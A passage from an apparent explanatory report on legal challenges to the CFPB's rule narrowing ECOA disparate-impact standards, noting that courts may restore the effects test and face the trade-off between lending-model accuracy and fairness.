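The October suit by the National Urban League and the Massachusetts community developers is in federal court in Massachusetts, according to Rouzer. It is the second challenge to the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. It is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The Bureau changed the regulation but not the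 Act, so a court that rejects its reading could restore the effects test. Judges would then have to decide how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer model, a question Upstart and its monitor could not settle.
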